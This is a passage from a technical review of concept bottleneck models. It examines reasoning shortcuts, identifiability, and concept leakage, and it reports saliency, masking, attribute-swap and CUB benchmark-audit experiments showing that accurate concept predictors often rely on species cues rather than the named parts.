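In the extreme case, two concepts always occur together. Raman and colleagues give the example of a dataset with cherries but no strawberries, in which "red fruit" and "circular fruit" are perfectly correlated. If we swapped the two predictors, every score would still match its label, so the data cannot determine which predictor should have which name.

Researchers have studied this kind of ambiguity most closely in neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with logical rules. Many of these models have the same two stages as a CBM, except that the second stage is a fixed rule supplied by a person. Training usually uses labels for the final answer but none for the concepts. A reasoning shortcut occurs when such a model gets the answers right using the wrong concepts.

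*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light, and every red light as a pedestrian, always chooses the right action, even if the rule is correct, the labels contain no errors and the training data cover every combination of pedestrians and lights. The mistake matters once the rule changes. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

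It is possible to count these shortcuts. Let *g* be the true concept values, *h*(*g*) the values the network reports, and *R* the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The network gets every training answer right if

*R*(*h*(*g*)) = *R*(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data

The intended solution is *h*(*g*) = *g*, and any other *h* that satisfies the equation is a shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) counts shortcuts this way.

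When the answer is the exclusive or (XOR) of two binary concepts, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give 1. The network can report each of the four pairs as either of the two that share its answer, so 2⁴ = 16 maps fit the data, and 15 of them are shortcuts. In the driving example, three combinations of pedestrian and red light mean "stop" and one means "go", so 3³ = 27 maps fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

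### What singles out the intended concepts

A problem is identifiable if only the intended solution fits the data. Marconato and colleagues attribute the number of shortcuts to the rule, the training data, the kinds of map the network can learn, and the training objective.

With some rules, such as 2*c*₁ + *c*₂, each of the four pairs of concept values gives a different answer, so the model must get both concepts right to answer correctly. With other rules, restricting the network reduces the possible shortcuts. For XOR, making the same network process each digit separately leaves only one shortcut, which swaps 0 and 1. If the answer is the sum of the two digits instead, that shortcut also disappears, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are different.

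More varied data can have the same effect. Suppose a network processes handwritten digits one at a time and learns from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Including 5 + 5 = 10 in the training data forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. Including 5 + 3 = 8 as well forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

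A few concept labels can also change the objective enough to break a tie. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a sum of 10, which nine pairs of digits can produce, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), and uses one labelled image of each digit to choose among them. This approach depends on the network placing images of the same concept close together, which is more plausible for digits than for concepts whose appearance varies widely.

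Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) prove in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that checking whether any shortcuts remain is coNP-complete, so no method can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. A quicker test is to look for two concept values that can be swapped without making any answer wrong. They show that finding no such swap is necessary but not sufficient to rule out shortcuts, because other kinds can remain. They also provide a slower algorithm that gives a definite answer.

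### When the label predictor is learned too

A CBM usually learns its label predictor instead of receiving a fixed rule. This creates more room for error because the label predictor can adapt to wrong concepts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call the resulting failures joint reasoning shortcuts. They count about 100,000 of them for the task of telling whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd.

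The paper also proves that these failures cannot occur under certain conditions. Its theorem assumes that each image determines its true concepts, that those concepts determine the answer, and that a model gains nothing by spreading probability across concept values that lead to different answers. If the count of joint shortcuts is also zero, every model that fits the data as well as possible has the intended concepts and rule, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or consistent renaming.

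Their results are consistent with this. They trained several models on pairs of handwritten digits without concept labels, then matched each learned concept to the true concept it fitted best. One task was to predict the sum of the digits, which has no shortcuts when the network processes each digit separately. The other was to predict whether the sum was odd, which has many shortcuts. The table shows F1 scores for a CBM and for DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic model that received the correct rule.

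| Model | Sum: answers | Sum: concepts | Odd or even: answers | Odd or even: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |

On the odd-or-even task, all six models scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on answers but between 0.07 and 0.49 on concepts. Accurate answers were almost no evidence of accurate concepts here, though they were good evidence in the first task. Both tasks used the same models, so the difference came from the task.

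These models were trained without concept labels, but an ordinary CBM is trained with them. Labels for every concept in every training image rule out wrong concept values on similar images, but Bortolotti and colleagues show that the label predictor can still make mistakes. In another odd-or-even experiment, the two digits in each training pair were both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. A model can get all of these pairs right by recording 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, then subtracting the second value from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, this gives −1, which is wrong. On such pairs, a CBM trained without concept labels had an F1 score of 0.01, compared with 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it was trained on. Full concept labels raised the score on the new pairs only to 0.40. Also training the label predictor directly on true concepts and answers raised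 it to 0.97.

Partial concept labels guarantee less, because a sufficiently flexible network can fit every labelled combination of concepts and still get others wrong. Marconato and colleagues note that, in the worst case, ruling out all shortcuts requires labels for every possible combination. CUB's 112 concepts have 2¹¹² possible combinations (about 5 × 10³³), though real birds show only a tiny fraction of them. In practice, far fewer labels can be enough. The evidence Marconato and colleagues review suggests that concept labels prevented shortcuts in benchmarks with digits and simple shapes, but not in BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes.

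Even when the concepts are identifiable, a concept predictor is correct under these theorems if it outputs the true values on inputs like the training data, whatever evidence it uses. If every red-winged bird in those data stood among reeds, and no other bird did, a predictor that detected only reeds would be correct. In theory, exceptions would rule it out, because a model that fits unlimited data perfectly must get them right too. But real predictors learn from limited data and make errors. With exceptions in one photograph in twenty, the reed predictor was still 95% accurate and beat an imperfect wing detector.

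## Do accurate concept predictors respond to the concept itself?

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps (also called saliency maps) to try to find out which pixels a CBM's concept scores depend on. They trained one model jointly and one independently on CUB, then chose photographs on which both had predicted the concept correctly.

For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird in both models. For "leg colour", none of the three methods of computing the map highlighted the leg.

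A saliency map that covers the whole bird is hard to interpret, though, because a network has to find the wing before it can classify its pattern, and the rest of the bird helps it find the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspected that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to CBMs, and they showed maps for only a few birds.

### Measuring where the evidence lies

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned such maps into a score for a whole model. For each photograph that contains a concept, they find the point where the concept's heat map peaks, centre a box of 90 × 90 pixels on it, and check whether the box contains the right body part. Their concept trustworthiness score is the average share of hits:

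*S* = (1/*C*) Σ_c (1/|*I*_c|) Σ_{x ∈ I_c} **1**[*r**_c(*x*) ⊆ *r*_c(*x*)]

Here *C* is the number of concepts, *I*_c is the set of photographs that contain concept *c*, *r*_c(*x*) is the box, and *r**_c(*x*) is the annotated location of the part. The last term is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

Huang and colleagues built standard CBMs on eight image networks. The models identified 77% to 82% of bird species correctly, but their trustworthiness scores were only 11.7% to 26.2%. A randomly placed box would score about 16%, because the box covers about that share of an image 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for these networks. The three transformer networks scored below 16%, and the five convolutional networks scored somewhat above it.

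Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, made a similar measurement on six CBM variants. Besides CUB, they used PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, two collections of photographs in which people have outlined the parts of animals, vehicles and other objects. Their energy pointing score is the share of a heat map that falls on the right region:

EPG = (sum of positive map values inside the region) / (sum of all positive map values)

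They computed the maps in three ways. The table shows the range over the six models and the average share of the picture that the region covers, which is what a perfectly even map would score. The accuracy column leaves out the minimal CBM variant, whose concept accuracy was only 72% on CUB and 77% on Pascal-Part.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Even map | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
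|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 95–96% | about 0.12 | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 |
| PartImageNet | 98–99% | about 0.07 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Pascal-Part | 96–97% | about 0.05 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 |

On Pascal-Part, most of the scores are barely better than a uniform map's, even though the concept predictions are almost always right. But some of these parts are too small for Grad-CAM to isolate. Grad-CAM uses the network's last feature grid, which here has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers about 2% of the picture, while an eyebrow covers about 0.1%. A Grad-CAM map could not score well on eyebrows even if the network used only the eyebrow pixels.

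The regions for CUB seem to cover the whole bird, since Alshami and colleagues list their sizes by species and describe them as bird masks. If so, a "wing" score based entirely on the head would count as perfectly placed. Even on this easier test, the result depends on the method. Guided Grad-CAM puts most of the evidence on the bird, while the other two methods put most of it elsewhere.

The methods also rank the models differently. On CUB, the minimal CBM came last under Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM but tied for first under input × gradient. The rank correlation between input × gradient and each of the other methods was near zero (−0.03) on CUB and negative on Pascal-Part. Heat maps are therefore a poor basis for choosing between CBMs, and a single map is weak evidence about what a score depends on.

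### Scores that predict more than the concept could

Margeloiu and colleagues also ran a test without heat maps. They trained CBMs to grade arthritis from knee x-rays using only one concept, such as the amount of joint narrowing, so each model had to base its grade on a single number. They compared each model with an oracle, which received the concept's true value instead of a prediction. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the grade, which runs from 0 to 3.

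| Model | One concept (range over ten concepts) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model beat the oracle on every concept. For the tenth concept, its error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the oracle. The oracle was given the concept's exact value, so the joint model could not have done so much better if its score had contained only that value. The score must also have contained other information about disease severity, which is leakage.

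A more innocent explanation is that radiologists rate each concept in coarse steps, and a continuous score might measure the same concept more finely. This could explain why the sequential model often did slightly better than the oracle, but it doesn't fit the joint model. The ten concepts differ greatly in how well they predict the grade, yet the ten single-concept joint models all had about the same error, close to that of a joint model with all the concepts. The choice of concept label apparently made little difference to the error.

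Alshami and colleagues found a larger gap on PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts, such as "fish tail", for 158 classes. A model given the true concepts classifies about 12% of images correctly. Three soft CBMs reached 71% to 75% class accuracy, with concept accuracy of 98% to 99%. Three hard CBMs, which pass only a yes or no for each concept to the classifier, reached 9% to 10% class accuracy. Most of the information the soft models used to classify images was therefore not in the concepts, even though nearly all their concept predictions were correct.

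To measure this, Alshami and colleagues used a leakage score from earlier work. For concept *i*, it is

CTL_i = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*_i; *y*) − *I*(*c*_i; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the label. The score is therefore the extra share of that uncertainty removed by knowing the predicted concept instead of the true one. Hard models had almost no leakage on any dataset, while soft models had more, especially on the two datasets of object parts.

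Alshami and colleagues also introduced a measure of purity, which is high if each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. They measure the distance between two concepts by their variation of information, VI, which is the uncertainty that remains about each once the other is known. They convert it into an agreement *A* = 1/(1 + VI), and define purity as the average gap between the best and second-best agreement:

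Purity = (1/*K*) Σ_i (*A*_i⁽¹⁾ − *A*_i⁽²⁾)

Hard models were purer than soft ones on all three datasets. However, even perfect yes-or-no predictions would have a purity of only 2/3 if the concepts were unrelated and each present in half of the images. Two such concepts are 2 bits apart, so their agreement is 1/3. With rarer concepts, the purity would be even lower.

Leakage and purity both compare predictions with labels, so neither shows which part of the image produced a score. A hard "red wing" predictor that responded only to reeds could do well on both. The hard models in this benchmark were pure and free of leakage, but their heat maps were no better placed than those of the soft models.

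Finally, Alshami and colleagues combine three of their measures into an "intervention risk":

Risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − Purity)

Soft models tended to have higher risk and higher label accuracy. The researchers call the risk formula a heuristic. It gives equal weight to three quantities with different practical ranges, and one of them changes with the choice of heat map. Calculating the risk doesn't involve correcting any concepts, so it can suggest that corrections may go wrong but doesn't measure how often they do.

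### Disturbing the rest of the picture

Researchers can also change part of the picture and see whether the score changes. Raman and colleagues define the local region *L*_j(*x*) of concept *j* as the smallest set of pixels that determines whether the concept is present. A concept predictor respects locality if changes outside this region leave its score the same. They propose three measures of locality, each averaged over the *k* concepts.

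Locality leakage is the largest change in the score that anyone can cause without touching the local region:

(1/*k*) Σ_j max |*g*_j(*x*′) − *g*_j(*x*)|, over all *x*′ that equal *x* inside *L*_j(*x*)

Despite its name, it has nothing to do with information about the label. Locality intervention replaces the altered picture with another picture from the dataset *X* that has the same value for the concept:

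(1/*k*) Σ_j max |*g*_j(*x*′) − *g*_j(*x*)|, over all *x*′ in *X* with *c*′_j = *c*_j

Locality masking covers part of the picture with a plain patch. If *M*_i(*x*) is the picture with the region of concept *i* covered, the two quantities to compare are

relevant: (1/*k*) Σ_j |*g*_j(*M*_j(*x*)) − *g*_j(*x*)|

irrelevant: (1/*k*) Σ_j mean over *i* of |*g*_j(*M*_i(*x*)) − *g*_j(*x*)|, where the regions of *i* and *j* do not overlap

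A genuine detector should have a high relevant value and a low irrelevant one.

Raman and colleagues first tested locality leakage on simple computer-generated pictures. Each picture had between one and eight fixed places, each holding a triangle or a square chosen independently of the others. All the trained models had perfect concept accuracy, but locality leakage was at least 0.4 for every model and 1.0 for a seven-layer network. In that network, changes elsewhere in the picture could completely reverse the prediction of whether a given place held a square.

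Deeper convolutional networks had more locality leakage, even when the researchers held the number of parameters constant. In simple fully connected networks, adding layers didn't consistently increase leakage. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on perturbed images didn't solve the problem without reducing accuracy.

These results are less serious than they sound because locality leakage is a worst case found by computer search, and neural networks are generally vulnerable to patterns designed to fool them. A network could respond only to the right shape in every ordinary picture and still fail this test. The masking results for the same seven-layer model suggest that it did respond mostly to the right shape. Covering the relevant shape changed the score by 0.500 on average, compared with 0.052 for an irrelevant one. These figures appear in the paper's table of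 results, although its caption describes masking as omitted for this dataset.

We would expect a perfect detector to give the value of 0.500. Suppose squares and triangles are equally common, and the detector's "square" score is 1 for a square, 0 for a triangle and *b* for an empty place. Covering a square changes the score by 1 − *b*, and covering a triangle changes it by *b*, so the average is 0.5 whatever *b* is.

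Two newer variants did better on one test and worse on the other. The CEM had lower locality leakage, at 0.724, but its masking values were similar for relevant shapes (0.380) and irrelevant ones (0.355). ProbCBM, which represents its uncertainty about each concept, showed the same pattern. Resisting designed disturbances and relying on the right shape are evidently different properties.

Locality intervention has the opposite weakness. If a predictor gives every picture in the dataset the correct score of 0 or 1, then any two pictures with the same concept value have the same score, and the measure is zero whatever evidence the predictor uses. In that case, a zero shows nothing beyond what perfect accuracy already shows. Raman and colleagues found that the measure fell as they trained predictors on more varied combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06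 for the shapes and 0.14 for both CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. More varied data made the scores more consistent, but we can't tell from this measure whether it also made the predictors rely on the right evidence.

### Covering parts of real photographs

For photographs, the masking test is the most informative of the three. On CUB, Raman and colleagues blacked out an area around a part's annotated centre, except for pixels closer to another part's centre. On COCO, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, they covered the object's bounding box.

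| Dataset | Model | Relevant region covered | Irrelevant region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Raman and colleagues take the small size of the relevant changes as a sign that the models can predict concepts without the part. On CUB, though, even a perfect detector would show only a modest average change, because most concepts are absent. Koh and colleagues give a ratio of 1 to 9, which would make one label in ten "present", but their models' error rates and F1 scores imply about one in five for the 112 concepts. If a perfect detector predicted "absent" whenever the part was hidden, its score would fall from 1 to 0 for the present concepts and stay at 0 for the rest, an average change of about 0.2. The CBM's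 change of 0.113 is a little over half of that, which gives some support to Raman and colleagues' interpretation.

The value for irrelevant regions is stronger evidence, because it should be near zero but is 0.107. Covering the belly changed the scores for the back about as much as covering the back did. The CEM's and ProbCBM's scores on CUB changed little when either kind of region was covered, so they are steadier but no more specific. But on COCO, the CBM's scores changed 50% more when the object itself was covered than when an irrelevant region was, so they depended partly on the object.

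A black patch makes a photograph of a bird look unnatural, so any patch might disrupt a network trained on ordinary photographs. Filling the patch with average values gave similar results, but that looks unnatural too. A better answer to this objection is that both conditions involve a patch. If the patch's unnaturalness disrupts the network equally in both, a genuine detector's output should still change more when the patch hides the right part.

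That answer assumes that the patch hides the part, but a patch that stops halfway to the next annotated point may leave much of a wing visible. Raman and colleagues checked this for tails by covering everything within a growing distance of the tail's centre. Even when that distance reached 30% of the picture's width, the confident predictions about tail colour and shape changed little. Raman and colleagues suggest that the model infers the tail from the chest, which often has the same colour.

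Huang and colleagues found that a CBM gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4% for one bird, and still gave it 82.7% after they removed the bird's head from the image. Saralajew and colleagues covered parts of the birds in CUB images and found that local concept scores used the head as a proxy for the body, wing and tail.

Huang and colleagues also ran a more systematic test, comparing two versions of a CBM that predicts concepts from small patches of the picture. One version had extra training terms that encourage the model to predict each concept from evidence in the right place. The two versions had similar concept accuracy on whole birds, but when the researchers blacked out the relevant parts, accuracy fell much further in the version with the extra terms. That version depended more on the parts, which nobody could have known from its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

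### Swapping one attribute of a bird

Masking removes a concept without replacing it. A more direct test is to replace the concept, for example by changing a blue jay's crown from blue to yellow, and check whether the model's concept predictions change to match. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides 38,400 synthetic pictures of this kind, with 50 for each of 768 combinations drawn from 33 CUB species and 32 new attributes.

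Image generators tend to produce an ordinary blue jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two pictures side by side from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, the generator averages its predictions for the two pictures wherever they are similar, which pulls the blue jay towards having a yellow crown. The generator then finishes the pictures separately, and the researchers discard the second one.

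The researchers generated 500 pictures for each combination and used a vision-language model to select the best 50. People then checked a sample for each attribute, and the researchers dropped attributes and combinations that often looked wrong. People judged 98.9% of the new attributes in the remaining pictures to be correct.

The researchers measured how often a model detected the new attribute and how often it correctly left out the old one. The table gives the second figure in reverse, as the share of pictures in which the model still reported the old attribute.

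| | New attribute reported | Old attribute still reported | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |
| CBM, independent | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| CBM, trained separately for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |

People's accuracy on CUB is low because the table compares what individual workers saw in a photograph with the majority answer for the species. The CBMs match that majority better than people do, but they are far worse than people at identifying what is in the new pictures.

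Most concepts are absent from most birds, so a conservative model will usually predict "absent". This makes a coin toss a poor baseline for how often the models found the new attribute, though Bader and colleagues stress that every model fell below it. The models trained separately for each concept predicted "absent" almost every time, which is why they never reported the old attribute either.

Both ordinary CBMs predicted the old attribute more often than the new one, even though only the new one was in the picture. When Alshami and colleagues repeated the test, all six variants did the same, predicting the old attribute in 39% to 50% of pictures and the new one in 28% to 34%.

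The CEM looks like an exception in the table, but its concept accuracy on CUB was unusually low. Alshami and colleagues trained a CEM that reached 96% on CUB. It predicted the new attribute in 33% of pictures and the old one in 48%, similar to the ordinary CBMs.

The models may have failed simply because the pictures were synthetic. Generated birds might differ from photographs in ways that networks detect but people overlook. Bader and colleagues used only species for which a classifier trained on CUB had recognised all 20 unedited synthetic birds, so the artificial style didn't prevent that classifier from recognising the species. But the classifier was a different network from the CBMs and had a different task. A stricter control would measure the same CBM's concept scores on synthetic birds before and after the swap.

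A model's errors can also help show whether it responds to the concept itself. Poor image quality might explain why a model misses a yellow crown, but not why it reports a blue one in particular. If the model infers the crown's color from the rest of the bird, we should expect it to answer blue. Pfungst's test with the wrong number of taps was convincing for the same reason.

The independent CBM must have responded to many of the new attributes, unless the synthetic style makes it predict more attributes in general. It predicted the new attributes 40.8% of the time in the altered pictures. In ordinary photographs, it was 95.9% accurate on the same attributes, so it can rarely have predicted ones that a species lacks. It resembles the earlier "red wing" predictor, which used both the wing and the reeds but usually followed the reeds when the two disagreed.

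Large pretrained models have a milder form of the problem. Bader and colleagues tested CLIP and five other vision-language models by having each choose one option from a list, such as the possible crown colours. The models chose the new attribute in 39% to 47% of pictures, compared with 9% for guessing and 92% for people. They chose the old attribute in 18% to 27%.

### Changing the background

The original CBM paper provides evidence in favour of these models. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training pictures, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test pictures, they shuffled the backgrounds, so the robins might all stand on grass.

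| Model | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.7% | – |
| Joint CBM | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The end-to-end network made considerably more mistakes than the CBMs here, although it had made fewer on ordinary CUB photographs. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the way species share concepts. In training, a network can learn to predict a species from a single background. But if twenty species have red wings, red wings appear on twenty backgrounds, and the network would have to learn all twenty to predict "red wing" from the background. It could instead learn a single feature of the wing.

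So predicting concepts can make a network less dependent on a proxy cue, and any explanation of CBMs' failures has to account for this. But the background still affected the concept predictors, whose error rate was about 7%, roughly twice the 3.1% to 3.4% on ordinary CUB photographs. About one label in five is "present", so always answering "absent" would give an error rate of about 20%. The concept predictors' error rate was about 65% lower than that, compared with about 84% lower on ordinary photographs.

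The experiment also left each bird intact, so a predictor that inferred wing colour from the head, or from the species as a whole, would have lost no accuracy when the background changed. The same CBM can therefore do well on this test and badly on SUB, where the rest of the bird is the misleading cue.

Koh and colleagues cautioned that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a task in which models must tell waterbirds from land birds on misleading backgrounds. CBMs relied on background concepts when given them. Retraining a linear CBM with only concepts about the bird raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points in the groups where it had done worst. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared concept-based and ordinary classifiers under several kinds of change to the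 image, and found that the bottleneck changed which disturbances affected the models but did not make them more robust to all of them.

### Conclusions that survive the objections

Each objection applies to only some of the tests. Disagreement between saliency methods weakens the evidence from the heat maps, but the masking and swapping experiments don't use them. Black patches are unnatural and SUB's birds are synthetic, but SUB's pictures have no patches and the masking tests use real birds. Several unrelated flaws would all have to bias the results in the same direction to account for everything found on CUB. More likely, these concept predictors, at accuracies around 96%, rely heavily on parts of the bird that their concepts don't describe.

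The knee x-ray and PartImageNet results support a separate conclusion, that soft concept scores can match their labels and still carry a great deal of other information. This conclusion doesn't depend on heat maps or altered pictures. The hard models avoid the problem, though on PartImageNet they lost most of the label accuracy as a result.

Many concept scores changed when the attribute did, and the scores for COCO objects and simple shapes depended at least partly on the correct region, so the tests don't show that concept scores are independent of their concepts. The order of CBM variants changes with the test, so the tests don't rank them reliably either.

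It is also unclear how far the findings about birds extend to other data. On CUB, a predictor can match all 112 class-level labels just by recognising the species. Where labels vary from picture to picture, as they do for knee x-rays, recognising the class is a less reliable way to predict them. Nobody has yet swapped a single concept in an x-ray, as Bader and colleagues did in images of birds.

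## Where does the accuracy on the standard bird benchmark come from?

The concept predictors that did badly on swapped and masked birds matched about 96% of CUB's concept labels. Saralajew and colleagues audited the benchmark to find the source of such accuracy. They compared the labels with what people had seen in each photograph, measured how much the concept scores reveal about the species, and restricted how much of the picture a concept predictor could use. They found that much of the accuracy can come from recognising the species, and that predictors get credit for this when they are scored against the usual labels.

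### Labels for a species and labels for a photograph

Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB's image-level labels agree with the class-level ones on about 82% of image–concept pairs. The workers who labeled the images had also rated their certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). Keeping only the answers rated 4 discarded nearly half of the pairs but raised agreement only to about 84%, so the workers' uncertainty doesn't explain the mismatch.

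In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present but the species' list marks it as absent. This can happen when the sexes differ and most of the photographs show males. In the rest, the list includes something the worker didn't see, often because the bird's pose or a branch hid it. If one class-level label in five is "present", as estimated earlier, these figures imply that nearly half of the concepts workers marked as present are missing from the species' list.

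A predictor that reproduced every worker's answer would therefore score about 82% against the class-level labels. The CBM and the CEM in the audit scored about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible in the image.

This is a little too strong, because some of the disagreements are the workers' mistakes. A predictor that saw each bird correctly would avoid those mistakes and agree with the majority more often than the workers did. But for such a predictor to reach 95%, the workers would have to be wrong on about 14% of all labels (assuming their mistakes are unrelated to the real exceptions). That error rate is possible for non-experts choosing among 15 colours, but it is high, so it is more likely that a good part of the 95% comes from recognising the species.

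*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from CUB. Most of the dataset's black terns have black underparts, but some have white ones. A model trained on class-level labels tends to predict black underparts for those birds too, and the prediction counts as correct because it matches the class-level label.

### Looking up the species

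As noted earlier, a model that always recognised the species could match every class-level label, simply by looking up the species' list of concepts. Real models make mistakes about species, but lookup would still do very well. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network named the right species for 82.5% of photographs. Suppose we gave it a table of each species' concepts. It would get every concept right on those photographs, and on the others it would get the share *s* that the true species and the mistaken one have in common:

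concept accuracy = 0.825 + 0.175 × *s*

If each concept were present in a fifth of species, two unrelated species would agree on about 68% of concepts, which gives a concept accuracy of 94%. Networks usually confuse similar species, so *s* is probably higher than 68%, and if it were 90%, the accuracy would be 98%. Koh and colleagues reported 97% for their CBMs, which is within this range. We would expect about the same accuracy from a species classifier with a lookup table, so this result doesn't show whether the CBMs do anything more.

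Testing the same models on image-level labels doesn't solve the problem. The CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels matched 94.6% of those labels, but only 81.1% of the image-level ones. Copying the class-level labels for the correct species would match about 82% of the image-level labels, which is more than the 80.0% matched by a CBM trained on image-level labels.

By the estimate above, workers marked about a quarter of the concepts as present, so always answering "absent" would score about 75%, only about 5 points below that 80.0%. This small margin is consistent with the low AUCs reported earlier for the CBM and CEM trained on these labels.

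### More species information than the concepts contain

The audit also tested how well the concepts alone identify the species. With class-level labels, they identify it perfectly. When Shin and colleagues replaced all of a CBM's concept predictions with the true class-level values, its error on CUB fell to 0%. Each species has its own list of 112 values, which works like a species code.

The result is very different with image-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from the workers' answers for each photograph. The best, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy. Gradient-boosted decision trees did almost as well, so the choice of classifier probably wasn't the main limit on accuracy.

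By comparison, published CBMs and CEMs often exceed 70%. Even when trained on image-level labels, the CBM reached 58.2% and the CEM 67.5%, both well above 37.5%. These models had to predict the concepts from pixels and made many errors, yet they beat a classifier that received the labels themselves. The jointly trained knee x-ray models also beat their oracle.

Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band" rather than a ceiling, for two reasons. The workers' mistakes destroy information that a good concept predictor could recover from the photograph. Yes-or-no labels also discard differences of degree. If one species has a slightly curved beak and another a strongly curved one, a score of 0.6 or 0.9 for "curved beak" could legitimately help separate them. The classifier was also trained on 4,796 photographs, about 24 per species, and more might have helped.

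A model with 45% species accuracy would therefore give little reason for suspicion, but at 70% it is reasonable to ask what other information the model uses. Some of that information may be harmless, as Espinosa Zarlenga argues for incomplete concept sets, but judging that requires knowing where it comes from.

### Recovering the species from the scores

The extra information could be in the concept scores, or it could reach the label predictor by another route. To find out which, Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted separate linear probes to predict the species from the concept scores, from those scores rounded to 0 or 1, and, for the CEM only, from the concept vectors. The table shows how often each probe predicted the right species.

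| Training labels | Model | Model's own answer | Scores | Rounded scores | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| Image-level | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Class-level | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |

They summarise the results as three gaps:

- bypass gap = accuracy of the model's own answer − accuracy from scores
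- encoding gap = accuracy from scores − accuracy from rounded scores
- embedding gap = accuracy from vectors − accuracy from scores

The CEM's bypass gap was 15.3 percentage points with image-level labels and 7.2 with class-level ones. Its embedding gaps were similar, at 16.3 and 5.3 points. So the CEM's vectors contain species information that its visible scores lack, and its label predictor uses the vectors. The same kind of probe came close to the CEM's own accuracy when given the vectors, which suggests that the bypass gap wasn't due to a weak probe.

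The CBM also had bypass gaps, of 1.0 and 3.6 points, although its label predictor receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of this gap arises because the CBM's label predictor was trained jointly with the rest of the network, while the probe was fitted afterwards. The CBM's gaps indicate how large the method's error can be. The CEM's gap of 15.3 points is far larger than that, but its gap of 7.2 points is less decisive.

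*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) also supports the finding about the vectors. It reports that CEMs classified CUB species about as accurately when trained with as few as 10% of the concepts. If the label depended mainly on the named concepts, removing most of them should have lowered accuracy more.

For the CBM, the extra information is in the scores themselves. The image-level CBM's scores were a poor guide to which photographs contained a concept, but the species could be identified from them 57.2% of the time, much more often than from the true image-level labels.

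Rounding is a common remedy for this kind of leakage, but its effect depends on the labels. With image-level labels, rounding lowered accuracy by 5.1 points for the CBM and 13.5 for the CEM, while with class-level labels it lowered accuracy by only 0.6 and 0.1 points. Rounding removes the information in a score's intermediate values, but the resulting list of zeros and ones can still identify the species.

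This also explains why the hard CBMs in Alshami and colleagues' benchmark reached 72% to 73% species accuracy on CUB, about the same as an ordinary network, with almost no measured leakage. The leakage score counts only information beyond what the true labels contain, and CUB's class-level labels already identify the species.

### Shrinking the patch

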